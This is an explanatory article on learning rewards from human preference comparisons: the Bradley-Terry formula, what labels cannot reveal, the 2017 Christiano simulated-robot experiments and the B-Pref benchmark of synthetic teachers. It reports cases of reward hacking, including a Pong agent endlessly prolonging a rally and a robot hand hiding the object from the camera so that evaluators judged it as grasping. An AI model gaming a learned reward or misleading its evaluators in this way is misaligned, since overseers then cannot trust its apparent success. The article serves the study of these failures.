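# Learning from human preference feedback when the true reward is fully known, partly known or unknown

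## Who knows the true reward, and what preference labels can reveal about it

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots and software agents from comparisons. A teacher, usually a person, watches two short recordings of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a numerical score to hundreds or thousands of these choices, then trains the robot to increase that score. The method suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily demonstrate or put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the form that most later work follows.

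The underlying technique, reinforcement learning, is trial and error guided by a score. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup of coffee on a shelf. The state at any moment consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the cup. The arm performs an action, such as a small turn of each motor, and a new state follows. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to every step, for instance −1 for each step until the cup is on the shelf and the run ends. A full recorded run is a trajectory, and a short clip from it is a segment. The sum of the rewards over either is its return. Training gradually changes the policy to raise the average return, which under this reward means placing the cup faster.

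That reward doesn't depend on what happens to the coffee, so the arm may well learn to slam a half-empty cup onto the shelf. The true reward is the function that would score behaviour exactly as the person intends. A proxy reward is a rough substitute, written by hand or generated by a program. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores highly on the proxy but badly on the true reward. Preference-based methods try to avoid the proxy by fitting a learned reward, usually a neural network, to people's comparisons.

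### Learner, teacher and experimenter

An experiment of this kind involves a learner, a teacher and an experimenter. The learner is the program that fits the reward and trains the policy. The teacher compares pairs of behaviour segments and gives each pair a preference label, which records the better segment or a tie. The experimenter sets up the task and later scores the trained policy. When researchers call a reward "known", they usually mean that the experimenter has it and the learner does not. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement explicitly. A ground-truth reward function generates the labels whenever no human does, is hidden during reward learning, and is then used to evaluate the resulting policies.

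When the teacher is human, the true reward is assumed to exist, but nobody can inspect it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a robot's user has a reward function that assigns a number to every action in every state. The robot never observes these numbers. It gets only answers to questions of the form "do you prefer trajectory A or B?" and perhaps a few imperfect demonstrations.

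Learning a reward that is already written in the simulator's code lets researchers test the learning method. Christiano and colleagues separate two kinds of evaluation. If a reward function generated the preferences, the experimenter can measure the trained policy on that same function, and ideally it does nearly as well as a policy trained on the function directly. If no such function exists, people can only describe the goal in words, watch the robot and judge its behavior. They note that the method would be practically useful when there is no reward function, so success with a known one matters mainly as evidence about the method.

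In a simulated task with a built-in reward, a program called a synthetic teacher can also compute preference labels from that reward, almost instantly and thousands of times. The simplest version, the oracle teacher, always prefers the segment with the higher return. The built-in reward is best called a benchmark reward, because experimenters treat it as the true reward by convention, and it may not capture what a person would want from the robot.

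| Situation | Who supplies the labels | What the learner starts with | How the experimenter scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward fully known: a benchmark reward in the simulator's code | Usually a synthetic teacher; sometimes people, for comparison | No reward, only the robot's own behaviour and the labels | Return under the benchmark reward, often divided by that of a policy trained directly on it (the normalised return) |
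| Partly known: the ingredients without their weights, or a proxy reward with errors | People, or simulated users whose weights the experimenter has chosen | The list of ingredients or the proxy reward, plus labels | Agreement with the chosen weights or rewards for simulated users; people's judgments for real ones |
| Unknown: at most a description in words | People | Behaviour and labels, sometimes demonstrations | Task success, people's judgments of the behaviour, and the share of unused labels that the learned reward predicts correctly (held-out accuracy) |

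Recent experiments often mix these arrangements. *CRED* (2026) concerns robots whose users weigh a set of considerations differently, but its simulations use ten invented users with known weights. The experimenter therefore knows each user's true reward, and the method is scored by the correlation between true and estimated rewards. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), the labels likewise come from scripted users, with deliberate errors added to make them more like human labels. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) gets its labels for a simulated arm from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, instead of a person. By contrast, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) deals with real robots that work from camera images, where much of the difficulty is designing a step-by-step reward by hand.

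### The basic loop

Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the sum of learned rewards.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments from those trajectories and sends them to the teacher.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the learned reward to fit all the labels collected so far.

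The new reward then goes back into the first process. This loop is deliberate, because the policy reaches new states as it improves and the teacher has to label behaviour there too. An untrained arm mostly flails near its starting position, and labels on that behaviour contain no information about how to set down a cup. Some implementations alternate between the steps instead of running them all at once. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* fits the reward to the growing set of labels, trains the policy on that reward, then collects more labels. On physical robots, the first process takes the most resources. According to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, proximal policy optimisation, the most common algorithm in simulation, needs too many fresh trials to be practical there, and the alternative is a class of algorithms that can reuse recorded experience.

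### From comparisons to numbers

To fit a reward to choices, the learner needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item has a positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score allows the score to take any value, positive or negative. For two segments A and B with returns G(A) and G(B), the formula becomes

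$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

If segment A has a return of 3 and segment B has a return of 2, their strengths are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e² ≈ 7.4, so the model gives A a probability of 20.1/27.5, or about 0.73, of being preferred. Equal returns give 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

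Fitting means choosing the learned reward that makes the recorded labels most probable, or equivalently the one that minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The pair (μ_A, μ_B) is (1, 0) if the teacher preferred A, (0, 1) if B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. With predicted returns of 3 and 2, a label for A costs −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. The correction is proportional to the surprise. A label for A pushes the two returns apart with a force of 0.27, and a label for B pushes them together with a force of 0.73. A tie costs least when the two predicted returns are equal.

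Each label applies to a whole segment, but the network has to output a reward for every step. A segment with a return of 3 might contain one excellent step or three fairly good ones. Only other comparisons, in which some of the same steps appear alongside different ones, can show which.

The plain formula also implies that teachers almost never err when the gap is large. People sometimes do, if only through inattention, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however large the gap.

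### Adding a constant

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. If the clips with returns of 3 and 2 are both ten steps long, adding 1 to the reward of every step changes the returns to 13 and 12. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73. Labels on clips of equal length therefore can't distinguish the two reward functions, no matter how many labels are collected.

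The constant no longer cancels when the clips differ in length. If the first clip lasts ten steps and the second six, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes their returns to −7 and −4, and the chance of preferring the first clip falls from 0.73 to about 0.05. Comparisons of unequal clips would therefore contain information about the constant, but researchers usually cut all clips to the same length.

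The missing constant can matter only when runs vary in length. If every run lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to every trajectory and does not change the ranking of policies. In the cup task, however, a run ends when the cup reaches the shelf. Adding 2 to every step turns the penalty of −1 into a reward of +1, so the best policy becomes holding the cup in the air for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues make the same point with a robot crossing a grid to a goal. In their grid-world experiments, learning with the Bradley-Terry formula on summed reward failed catastrophically on tasks of varying length unless they added a fix, with both synthetic and human labels.

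One fix is to forbid early endings. Christiano and colleagues did this, but for a different reason: an ending can reveal information about the goal. Another fix is to add steps worth zero reward after the task ends and include them in the labelled clips, which gives the learner a fixed reference point. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tested this second fix in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. It helped, but an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the task still frequently appeared.

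Preference labels also leave the reward ambiguous when the comparisons fall into separate groups. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates a classical result that Bradley-Terry scores are determined up to one added constant only if a chain of comparisons links all the items. If teachers compare cup placements only with other cup placements, and drawer openings only with other drawer openings, the labels don't determine how a good placement ranks against a good opening. A neural network will still output scores for both, but their relative order depends on how the network happens to generalise.

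### Changing the scale

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best, but it does change the probabilities in the formula. Doubling the returns of 3 and 2 to 6 and 4 raises the predicted preference from 0.73 to 0.88, and multiplying the original returns by ten reduces the chance of a label favoring the lower return to one in 22,000. Larger rewards have the same effect on labels as a more careful teacher, so labels cannot separate the two if the teacher's carefulness is unknown. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves a version of this for several teachers of differing reliability: only the product of a teacher's reliability and the difference in reward affects the labels, so halving every reward and doubling every teacher's reliability leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

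A benchmark reward has arbitrary units, so a synthetic teacher that makes Bradley-Terry errors might label pairs almost at random or almost without error if the reward is not rescaled. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the reward before any labelling so that the average preference probability over its evaluation pairs is 0.9.

With an oracle teacher, by contrast, no finite scale for the learned reward fits the labels best. Once the reward ranks every labelled pair correctly, doubling it lowers the loss (from 0.31 to 0.13 on a pair whose rewards differ by 1), and each further doubling lowers it again. In practice, a penalty on large network weights stops the reward from growing indefinitely, and Christiano and colleagues rescale it to zero mean and constant standard deviation before training the policy on it.

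### What preferences cannot detect

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out in general which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They ask whether a change to a reward function alters the labels and whether it alters the best policy. A change that alters neither is harmless, but one that alters the best policy without altering the labels is dangerous.

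| Change to the reward | Labels that fail to show it | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant added to every step | Segments of equal length | None if all runs last equally long; can reverse the goal if they do not |
| Every reward multiplied by the same positive number | Error-free labels; noisy ones too if the teacher's reliability is unknown | None |
| Potential shaping (bonuses that cancel out over a run) | Complete runs, if the potential is the same at every starting state | None |
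| Any change in situations the robot cannot reach | Any labels on the robot's own runs | None in that environment, possibly large in another |
| Rewards stretched unevenly, with their order kept | Error-free labels, in some tasks | Can change it |

Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor by which many formulations shrink later rewards. If γ = 1 and the potential is 5 while the arm is gripping the cup and 0 otherwise, the arm gains 5 when it takes hold and loses 5 when it lets go, so the two cancel over a complete run. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding these terms and rescaling the reward by a positive factor preserve the best policy, and that any other change may make a different policy best unless one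 knows more about the task. Short clips can reveal the shaping because a clip may include the grip but end before the release.

The row on unreachable situations matters once a learned reward is used outside the environment where it was learned. If the arm trained in a simulator without glass objects, the labels don't constrain the learned reward for breaking a glass. Skalse and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible when the two environments have very different reachable states, which can easily happen when a robot moves from simulation to a kitchen.

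As the last row implies, a teacher who errs in the Bradley-Terry manner can reveal more than one who never errs. Error-free labels give only the order of the returns, whereas the frequency of errors shows how far apart they are. An example from Knox and colleagues, adapted to the cup, shows why the distance matters. Placing the cup gently earns 0. Tossing it earns 11 if it lands upright and −10 if it smashes, with even odds, so tossing is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If landing upright earns 9 instead of 11, the average drops to −0.5 and placing the cup gently is better. An oracle teacher who compares outcomes ranks the landed toss first, the gentle placement second and the smashed cup last in both cases, so no number of these labels can show which action is best.

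The theorem assumes unlimited labels, so it doesn't show how much the errors help in practice. At the scale just given, a Bradley-Terry teacher would prefer the gentle placement to the landed toss about 17 times in a million when the prize is 11, and about 123 times in a million when it is 9. Nobody will collect enough labels to detect that difference. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the teacher would prefer the landed toss 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, a difference that a few hundred repeats of the same comparison would begin to reveal. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the extra information depends on the exact form of the errors, and other kinds of human error need not supply it.

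Knox and colleagues also construct tasks without randomness in which the ambiguity arises because the clips are too short. Say the arm can end the task by dropping the cup, for a penalty of 4, or by taking two careful steps. If each careful step has a penalty of 1, the careful steps are better (2 against 4). If each has a penalty of 3, dropping the cup is better (4 against 6). An oracle teacher who sees one step at a time prefers a careful step to the drop in both cases.

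### When the formula describes the teacher wrongly

All of these limits hold even if the teacher compares summed rewards. A synthetic teacher is built to do so, but people may not. Under the earlier reward of −1 per step, a two-step clip of the arm moving toward the shelf and a two-step clip of it moving away both have a return of −2. The formula therefore predicts an even split, yet most viewers would surely pick the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how much a clip's decisions fall short of the best available ones. In their data from human subjects on a simulated delivery task, regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did.

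If people do judge by regret and the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner fits an estimate of the optimal advantage, as Knox and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward by mistake does no harm, because the best policies stay the same, and it even speeds up training. Using an estimate is riskier, because its errors can give a positive total to a loop of actions that returns the robot to where it started. The robot will then repeat the loop forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, it will hurry to finish even where it should carry on. The mistake changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and in 73 of those 75 the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted whether the mistake would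 help or hurt. These results may explain why assuming that people judge by summed reward has worked as well as it has, even though the assumption is doubtful.

Attitudes to risk raise the same issue. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates a robot moving among pedestrians, with 50 random outcomes for each action. One synthetic teacher weighs outcomes by their actual probabilities, while another distorts both values and probabilities in the way psychologists have described in people. Learners chose better actions in new scenes when their model of the teacher matched how the teacher chose.

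The true reward may also depend on facts missing from the learner's current observation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers this case. For example, an opaque cup looks the same full or empty, but a teacher will judge a sudden tilt very differently after watching someone fill it. A learned reward that uses only the current camera image must score both cases the same, no matter how many labels it is trained on. One that uses the history can separate them, to the extent that it estimates the cup's contents accurately.

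## The 2017 simulated robot experiments: a known reward hidden from the learner

The standard test of preference-based learning comes from the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues. It hides a benchmark reward from the learner, then uses that reward to score the trained policy. Akrour and colleagues had trained policies from comparisons in 2012 and 2014, but on small problems and by comparing complete runs. Christiano and colleagues used tasks with dozens of degrees of freedom. They also switched to comparing short clips, which let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

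The eight robot tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning problems, and run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, most of them linear and the rest quadratic. The human teachers were mainly contractors who knew neither the robots nor the algorithm and worked from a short written guide.

| Task | Robot | What the guide asked contractors to prefer |
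|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg | Movement to the right; if about equal, the higher body |
| Walker | Two legs | Movement to the right; if about equal, the higher body |
| Swimmer | A chain of links in fluid | The fastest movement to the right |
| Cheetah | A flat two-legged runner | The fastest movement to the right |
| Ant | Four legs | Standing upright, or failing that a higher body; then speed to the right |
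| Reacher | A jointed arm | The tip close to a target throughout the clip |
| Pendulum | A pole on a cart | The pole pointing roughly up |
| Double pendulum | Two linked poles on a cart | Both poles pointing up, with the cart near the centre |

People who could see the reward functions wrote this guide, and it is quite specific. For Reacher, it states that a clip spent half near the target and half far away is worse than one spent at a medium distance. The human part of the experiment therefore tests whether people can convey a goal that someone else has already described to them, which is easier than working out what they want as they go.

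### The algorithm in detail

Training starts with a robot that moves at random. The program cuts its runs into clips of 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 simulation steps depending on the task. The teacher gives a quarter of its labels at this stage, so with a total of 700 it compares 175 pairs of clips. After that, the policy, the teacher and the reward network run asynchronously, each using the latest output of the others. The labelling rate after T steps is proportional to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), so it halves after two million steps and falls to a quarter after six million. The early labels give the policy a usable reward to start from, and the later ones cover behaviour that the robot has only just learned.

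For each pair, a person clicks left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the last kind.

The learned reward is the average of an ensemble of three small neural networks, each with two layers of 64 units. Each network trains on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with repeats allowed, so the three end up slightly different. About 37% of the labels (a fraction 1/e) are held out from each network's training. The program adjusts the penalty on large weights to keep the loss on these held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A much larger ratio would mean that the network had memorised its labels.

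Preference labels don't determine the scale of a reward, so the program normalises each network's output before averaging. Otherwise a network whose outputs were ten times larger than the others' would determine the average almost entirely. In these experiments, the program then rescales the averaged reward to a standard deviation of 1. The scale matters because the policy's training objective includes a small bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, which keeps the robot trying new actions. If the rewards were tiny, the bonus would outweigh them.

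The ensemble also helps to choose the questions. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, computes each network's predicted probability that the first clip wins, and sends the teacher the pairs whose predictions vary most. If the three predictions for a pair are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their variance is high and the program selects the pair. If they are all 0.5, the average is the same, but the networks agree that the clips are about equally good, so the program skips the pair. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and would ideally choose the question whose answer they expect to improve the result most.

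The allowance for random answers changes the predicted probability from P to 0.05 + 0.9P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. This limits the effect of a mistaken click. Suppose the predicted returns differ by 10 and the teacher clicks the wrong clip. Without the allowance, that label has a loss of about 10, and training will distort the whole reward function to reduce it. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and hardly changes if the gap grows or shrinks a little, so the label has almost no effect on training.

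Any reinforcement learning algorithm could then train the policy, but this reward keeps changing during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which learns from fresh runs and limits how far each update can move the policy. Algorithms that reuse old experience would learn from rewards assigned by earlier versions of the network.

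### Keeping the goal out of the simulator

A simulator can reveal the goal even when the reward function is hidden. In the Gym versions of several tasks, for example, the run ends when the robot falls over. The documentation of Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, lists the current settings for Hopper. The robot receives one point per step for staying "healthy", further reward for forward speed, and a small penalty for motor effort. The run ends immediately when the robot is no longer healthy.

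A learner that has received no labels might happen to output a reward of +1 at every step. If the episode ends when the Hopper falls, a Hopper that falls after 50 steps collects 50, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000. Reinforcement learning will therefore teach it to balance, and its benchmark score will rise even though preferences contributed nothing. If the learner happens to output −1 at every step instead, the best policy is to fall immediately.

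The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, warns that some common tasks of this kind require the learner to find only "a single bit: the sign of the reward". Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built two tiny tasks to expose the problem. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the run early. Every step earns +1 in the first task, so long runs are better, and −1 in the second, so short runs are better. They tested three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched an expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second, while the third had the opposite bias. Someone who tested an implementation on only one task might have concluded that it worked perfectly.

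Christiano and colleagues therefore let the run continue after a fall and changed the hidden reward to penalize leaving the permitted range. An oracle teacher's labels reflect this penalty, and the contractors' guide covers falls by favoring a higher body. The learner has to find out from the labels that falling is bad.

This change alters the task as well as the test. A fallen Hopper has the rest of the run to get up or crawl, and whether fast crawling scores higher than cautious hopping depends on the size of the penalty. In 2022, Knox and colleagues advised researchers who make all runs the same length to explain how this affects which policies count as best. In 2023, Knox and colleagues suggested that the practice may have become common partly because the usual preference formula performs badly when lengths vary.

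Christiano and colleagues also removed the Gym tasks' penalties for large torques (the turning forces of the motors), which a person watching a video can't see. If the penalties had stayed, an oracle teacher would have based its labels partly on information that no human teacher had, and the final score would have penalised the human-taught robots for something their teachers couldn't teach. Removing the penalties makes the comparison fair, but it also brings the benchmark reward closer to what video can convey. On a physical robot, large torques still use energy and wear out parts, and a reward learned from video alone may well ignore them.

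Both precautions are still relevant. By default, the imitation library now stops with an error if someone trains this algorithm on runs of varying length. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), runs no longer end when the simulated Ant falls, and a lunar landing task always lasts 250 steps.

### Results on the eight tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained each robot in separate runs with 700 human labels, with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from an oracle teacher, and with the real reward. They published learning curves but no table of final scores. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the real reward in all eight tasks, although progress was less stable and varied more between runs. At the contractors' average speed of three to five seconds per question, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes.

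Robots trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the real reward, even though the oracle's labels contain no information that the reward lacks. The learned reward may be easier to learn from, because the network tends to assign positive reward to whatever usually comes before success, so the robot gets useful signals earlier. Christiano and colleagues add in the conference version of the paper that the relative scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus may be responsible, in which case the advantage is an incidental result of the training settings.

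Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as useful as roughly 350 to 700 synthetic ones. This estimate is weaker than the synthetic results because the method varies between runs, and each human curve shows a single run while each synthetic curve averages five. An author labelled the clips for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

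On the Ant task, by contrast, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones, though the size of the advantage is uncertain because there was only one human run. The advantage apparently came from the contractors' instructions to put standing upright first. The benchmark reward also has a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning. The oracle ranks clips exactly as the final score does, whereas the contractors followed a simpler rule that got the robot onto its feet before rewarding speed. A teacher who departs from the benchmark reward can therefore produce a better score on it, so agreement with the reward is an imperfect measure of how useful the labels are.

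The robot results make the method look better than the same paper's harder tests on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human labels per game. In those games, human labels often performed about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller, and in Qbert the player trained on human labels never got past the first level.

### Removing parts of the algorithm

A known reward also makes it easier to find out which parts of a method matter. Christiano and colleagues tried six variations on the robot tasks, using 700 synthetic labels and five runs each. That makes 30 trained policies per task, which can all be scored automatically with the hidden reward.

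Two variations support the basic design. When the teacher compared single steps instead of clips, the results were much worse for the same number of labels. Longer clips give more information per comparison but less per frame. People need some time to understand even a very short clip, but above a certain length, the time they need grows with the length of the clip. The experiments used clips of roughly that length. In the other variation, the oracle gave the exact return of each clip and the network learned to predict it. An exact return contains strictly more information than a comparison, but comparisons worked much better on the robots, probably because returns vary greatly in size, which makes them hard to predict, while a comparison requires only the right order.

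The evidence for choosing questions by disagreement is weak. On some tasks, the method did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found no improvement over random choice in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and dropped the method. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that it helped a simulated four-legged robot to walk but did not help on the easier Walker and Cheetah tasks.

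### Labels at the start or throughout

Christiano and colleagues single out the variation in which all labels come from the start of training. It performed poorly. Without new labels, the learned reward is only a guess in the states that the policy reaches later. Since training pushes the policy toward high predicted reward, the policy tends to find states where the prediction is too high.

The clearest example is Pong, the Atari table tennis game. When labels were collected only at the start of training, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg, who also co-wrote the paper on these experiments, describe this as reward hacking that occurs when feedback stops too early. With continuing feedback, a teacher would soon compare clips of the endless rally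 with clips of a won point, and the labels would correct the learned reward.

Later experiments suggest that the main issue is whether a learned reward can train a new policy, rather than how many labels it was learned from. Ibarz and colleagues took learned rewards from successful runs with 6,800 labels, froze them, and used them to train new policies from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better than the originals in any of nine games, and in three they did much worse, with the predicted reward rising while the game score collapsed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern on the simulated Cheetah. Longer training between rounds of labelling improved the original policy but made the frozen reward worse at training a new one, perhaps because most of the labelled clips then showed good running and few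 showed the stages leading up to it. The 2017 test can't detect this problem because it scores only the policy trained alongside the learned reward.

Collecting labels throughout training also has a weakness, because the questions come from the robot's current behaviour, which depends on the current learned reward. Freire and colleagues describe a case where the robot happens to reach an excellent state that no clip has yet shown. The network's output there is arbitrary, and so probably lower than for a decent state that earlier clips have shown. Training can then steer the robot away from the excellent state before the teacher ever gets to label it.

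They tested this with a path of ten two-way choices that gives a reward only if every choice is correct, so choosing at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. The 2017 method did worse on this task than algorithms that learn from demonstrations, which can copy the route. Across their tasks, results were most stable when the robot took a random action 10% of the time while generating clips. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, still describe existing preference-based methods as often settling too early on mediocre policies.

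### The backflip and the one-legged run

Christiano and colleagues then used the same settings to teach behaviour for which the simulator had no reward. Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 questions in less than an hour. Cheetah learned to run forward on one leg with 800 questions, also in under an hour. In the driving game Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 questions to stay level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it.

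According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds per clip, 900 pairs amount to 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of that experience.

These results have no score. The authors described each goal in words, supplied the labels themselves, watched the robot and published videos. This qualitative test is closer to the method's intended use than the quantitative one, but it gives much less evidence. There are no repeated runs to average and no curve to show when learning stalled, and the people who trained the robot also judged the result. It is hard to tell from a good video how often the same procedure would fail. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* later introduced an open-source version of the system. According to the readme of a copy of that code, *rl-teacher*, all its demonstration videos, including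 a backflip, are cherry-picked. An independent reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, reports success with Pong from synthetic labels and with the Enduro behaviour from human ones, but its listed milestones include no robot tasks.

Video can also mislead the judge and the teacher in the same way. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object. Adding thick lines to the image as depth cues solved that problem. A benchmark reward that measured contact with the object would have given the robot a low score, but without one, somebody has to notice the failure.

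The backflip is a less pure case of an unknown reward than it looks. In the paper, the authors write that it is unclear how to write a reward for such behaviour by hand. OpenAI's post, published at about the same time, gives one that took the team two hours:

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b)$$

Here ω is the speed of backward rotation, h the robot's height, p the sum of each motor's action times the speed of its joint, and b the robot's backward speed. A Hopper trained on this formula performs a backflip, but OpenAI found it much less elegant than the backflip trained from preferences. If the team had also scored the preference-trained robot on the formula, a low score would have meant little, because the formula leaves out elegance.

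How far the success on known rewards carries over to cases like the backflip is a matter of judgment. Christiano and colleagues used the same settings for both, which supports the comparison because it rules out special tuning for the backflip. But they admit that the eight benchmark rewards are so simple that an easier method could have learned them. They chose a neural network because they wanted to go on to goals with no such simple formula, and the quantitative test does not directly measure performance on those goals.

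### What has replaced the parts

Most components of the 2017 system are now out of date. Lee and colleagues replaced TRPO with an algorithm that reuses old experience and recalculates all stored rewards whenever the learned reward changes. They used it to teach Hopper a backflip with 50 questions. *B-Pref* (2021) replaced the flawless oracle with synthetic teachers that make mistakes. Heo et al. (2026) favour questions about clips that the current policy would be likely to produce, and reset the reward network when it relies too heavily on early labels (*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*). *MAPL* (2026) replaces people with several pretrained models that judge separate aspects of a walking robot's movement, such as stability and smoothness.

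Fitting a Bradley-Terry model and hiding the benchmark reward from the learner both remain common. The rule against collecting labels only once has exceptions. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people label trajectories and tag the reasons for their choices, such as safety or predictability, and the reward network learns from this fixed set of labels and reasons. The robot then trains on the sum of the learned reward and an ordinary task reward, which may limit the harm where the learned reward is unreliable.

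## B-Pref: a benchmark with synthetic teachers that make mistakes

People sometimes click the wrong clip, lose concentration or can't choose between similar clips. The oracle teacher in the 2017 experiments does none of these things, so good results with it don't show that an algorithm will cope with a person. In 2021 researchers also had no common set of tasks for comparing their algorithms. *B-Pref* addressed both problems with four standard tasks and six synthetic teachers. One teacher is the oracle, and each of the others differs from it in one way.

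Human teachers would have been more realistic, but they are too slow for testing many algorithms. A flawed synthetic teacher gives some wrong labels, but the experimenter can still score the policy on the exact benchmark reward that the labels are based on.

### How the teacher answers a question

One program produces all six teachers. Given two clips, it goes through these steps:

1. If both clips have a return below a skip threshold, it discards the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
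2. If the two returns differ by less than a tie threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, using the probability below.
4. It then reverses its choice with probability ε, to imitate an accidental click.

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G_\gamma(A) - G_\gamma(B))}}, \qquad G_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t and H is the number of steps in the clip. The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches the oracle. The memory factor γ controls how much the early part of the clip counts. Every step counts equally at γ = 1, while at γ = 0.9 each step counts 10% less than the one after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

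Each task has its own scale of reward, so *B-Pref* sets the thresholds to 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If the robot earns 600 over 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step clip, and each threshold is 3. As the robot improves, the thresholds rise and the teacher becomes stricter.

Suppose this robot produces two 50-step clips. In clip A it walks well and then stumbles, earning 0.9 per step in the first half and 0.3 in the second, for a return of 30. In clip B it starts badly and recovers, earning 0.3 and then 0.8, for a return of 27.5. The six teachers respond as follows:

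| Teacher | Setting that differs from the oracle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Noisy ("Stoc") | β = 1 | A with probability 0.92, otherwise B |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.90, otherwise B |
| Short-memory ("Myopic") | γ = 0.9 | B |
| Skip | Skip threshold of 3 | A, since both returns are well above 3 |
| Equal | Tie threshold of 3 | A tie, since the returns differ by only 2.5 |

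The short-memory teacher chooses B because its weighted sums are about 3.4 for A and 7.6 for B. It makes this choice every time, so asking again won't correct it.

The noisy and Mistake teachers have similar error rates on this pair, but if the returns differed by 25, the noisy teacher would almost never choose the worse clip, while the Mistake teacher would still do so one time in ten. *B-Pref* adapts the two thresholds to each task's reward scale but keeps β at 1 for every task, so the noisy teacher may be much less reliable on one task than on another.

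### Four tasks and how to score them

Two of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. A two-legged Walker has to walk in one, and a four-legged Quadruped has to walk in the other. The other two come from Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, which has to press a button (Button Press) or sweep an object into a hole (Sweep Into). In all four tasks, the learner receives measurements such as joint positions instead of camera images, and the benchmark reward gives some signal at every step.

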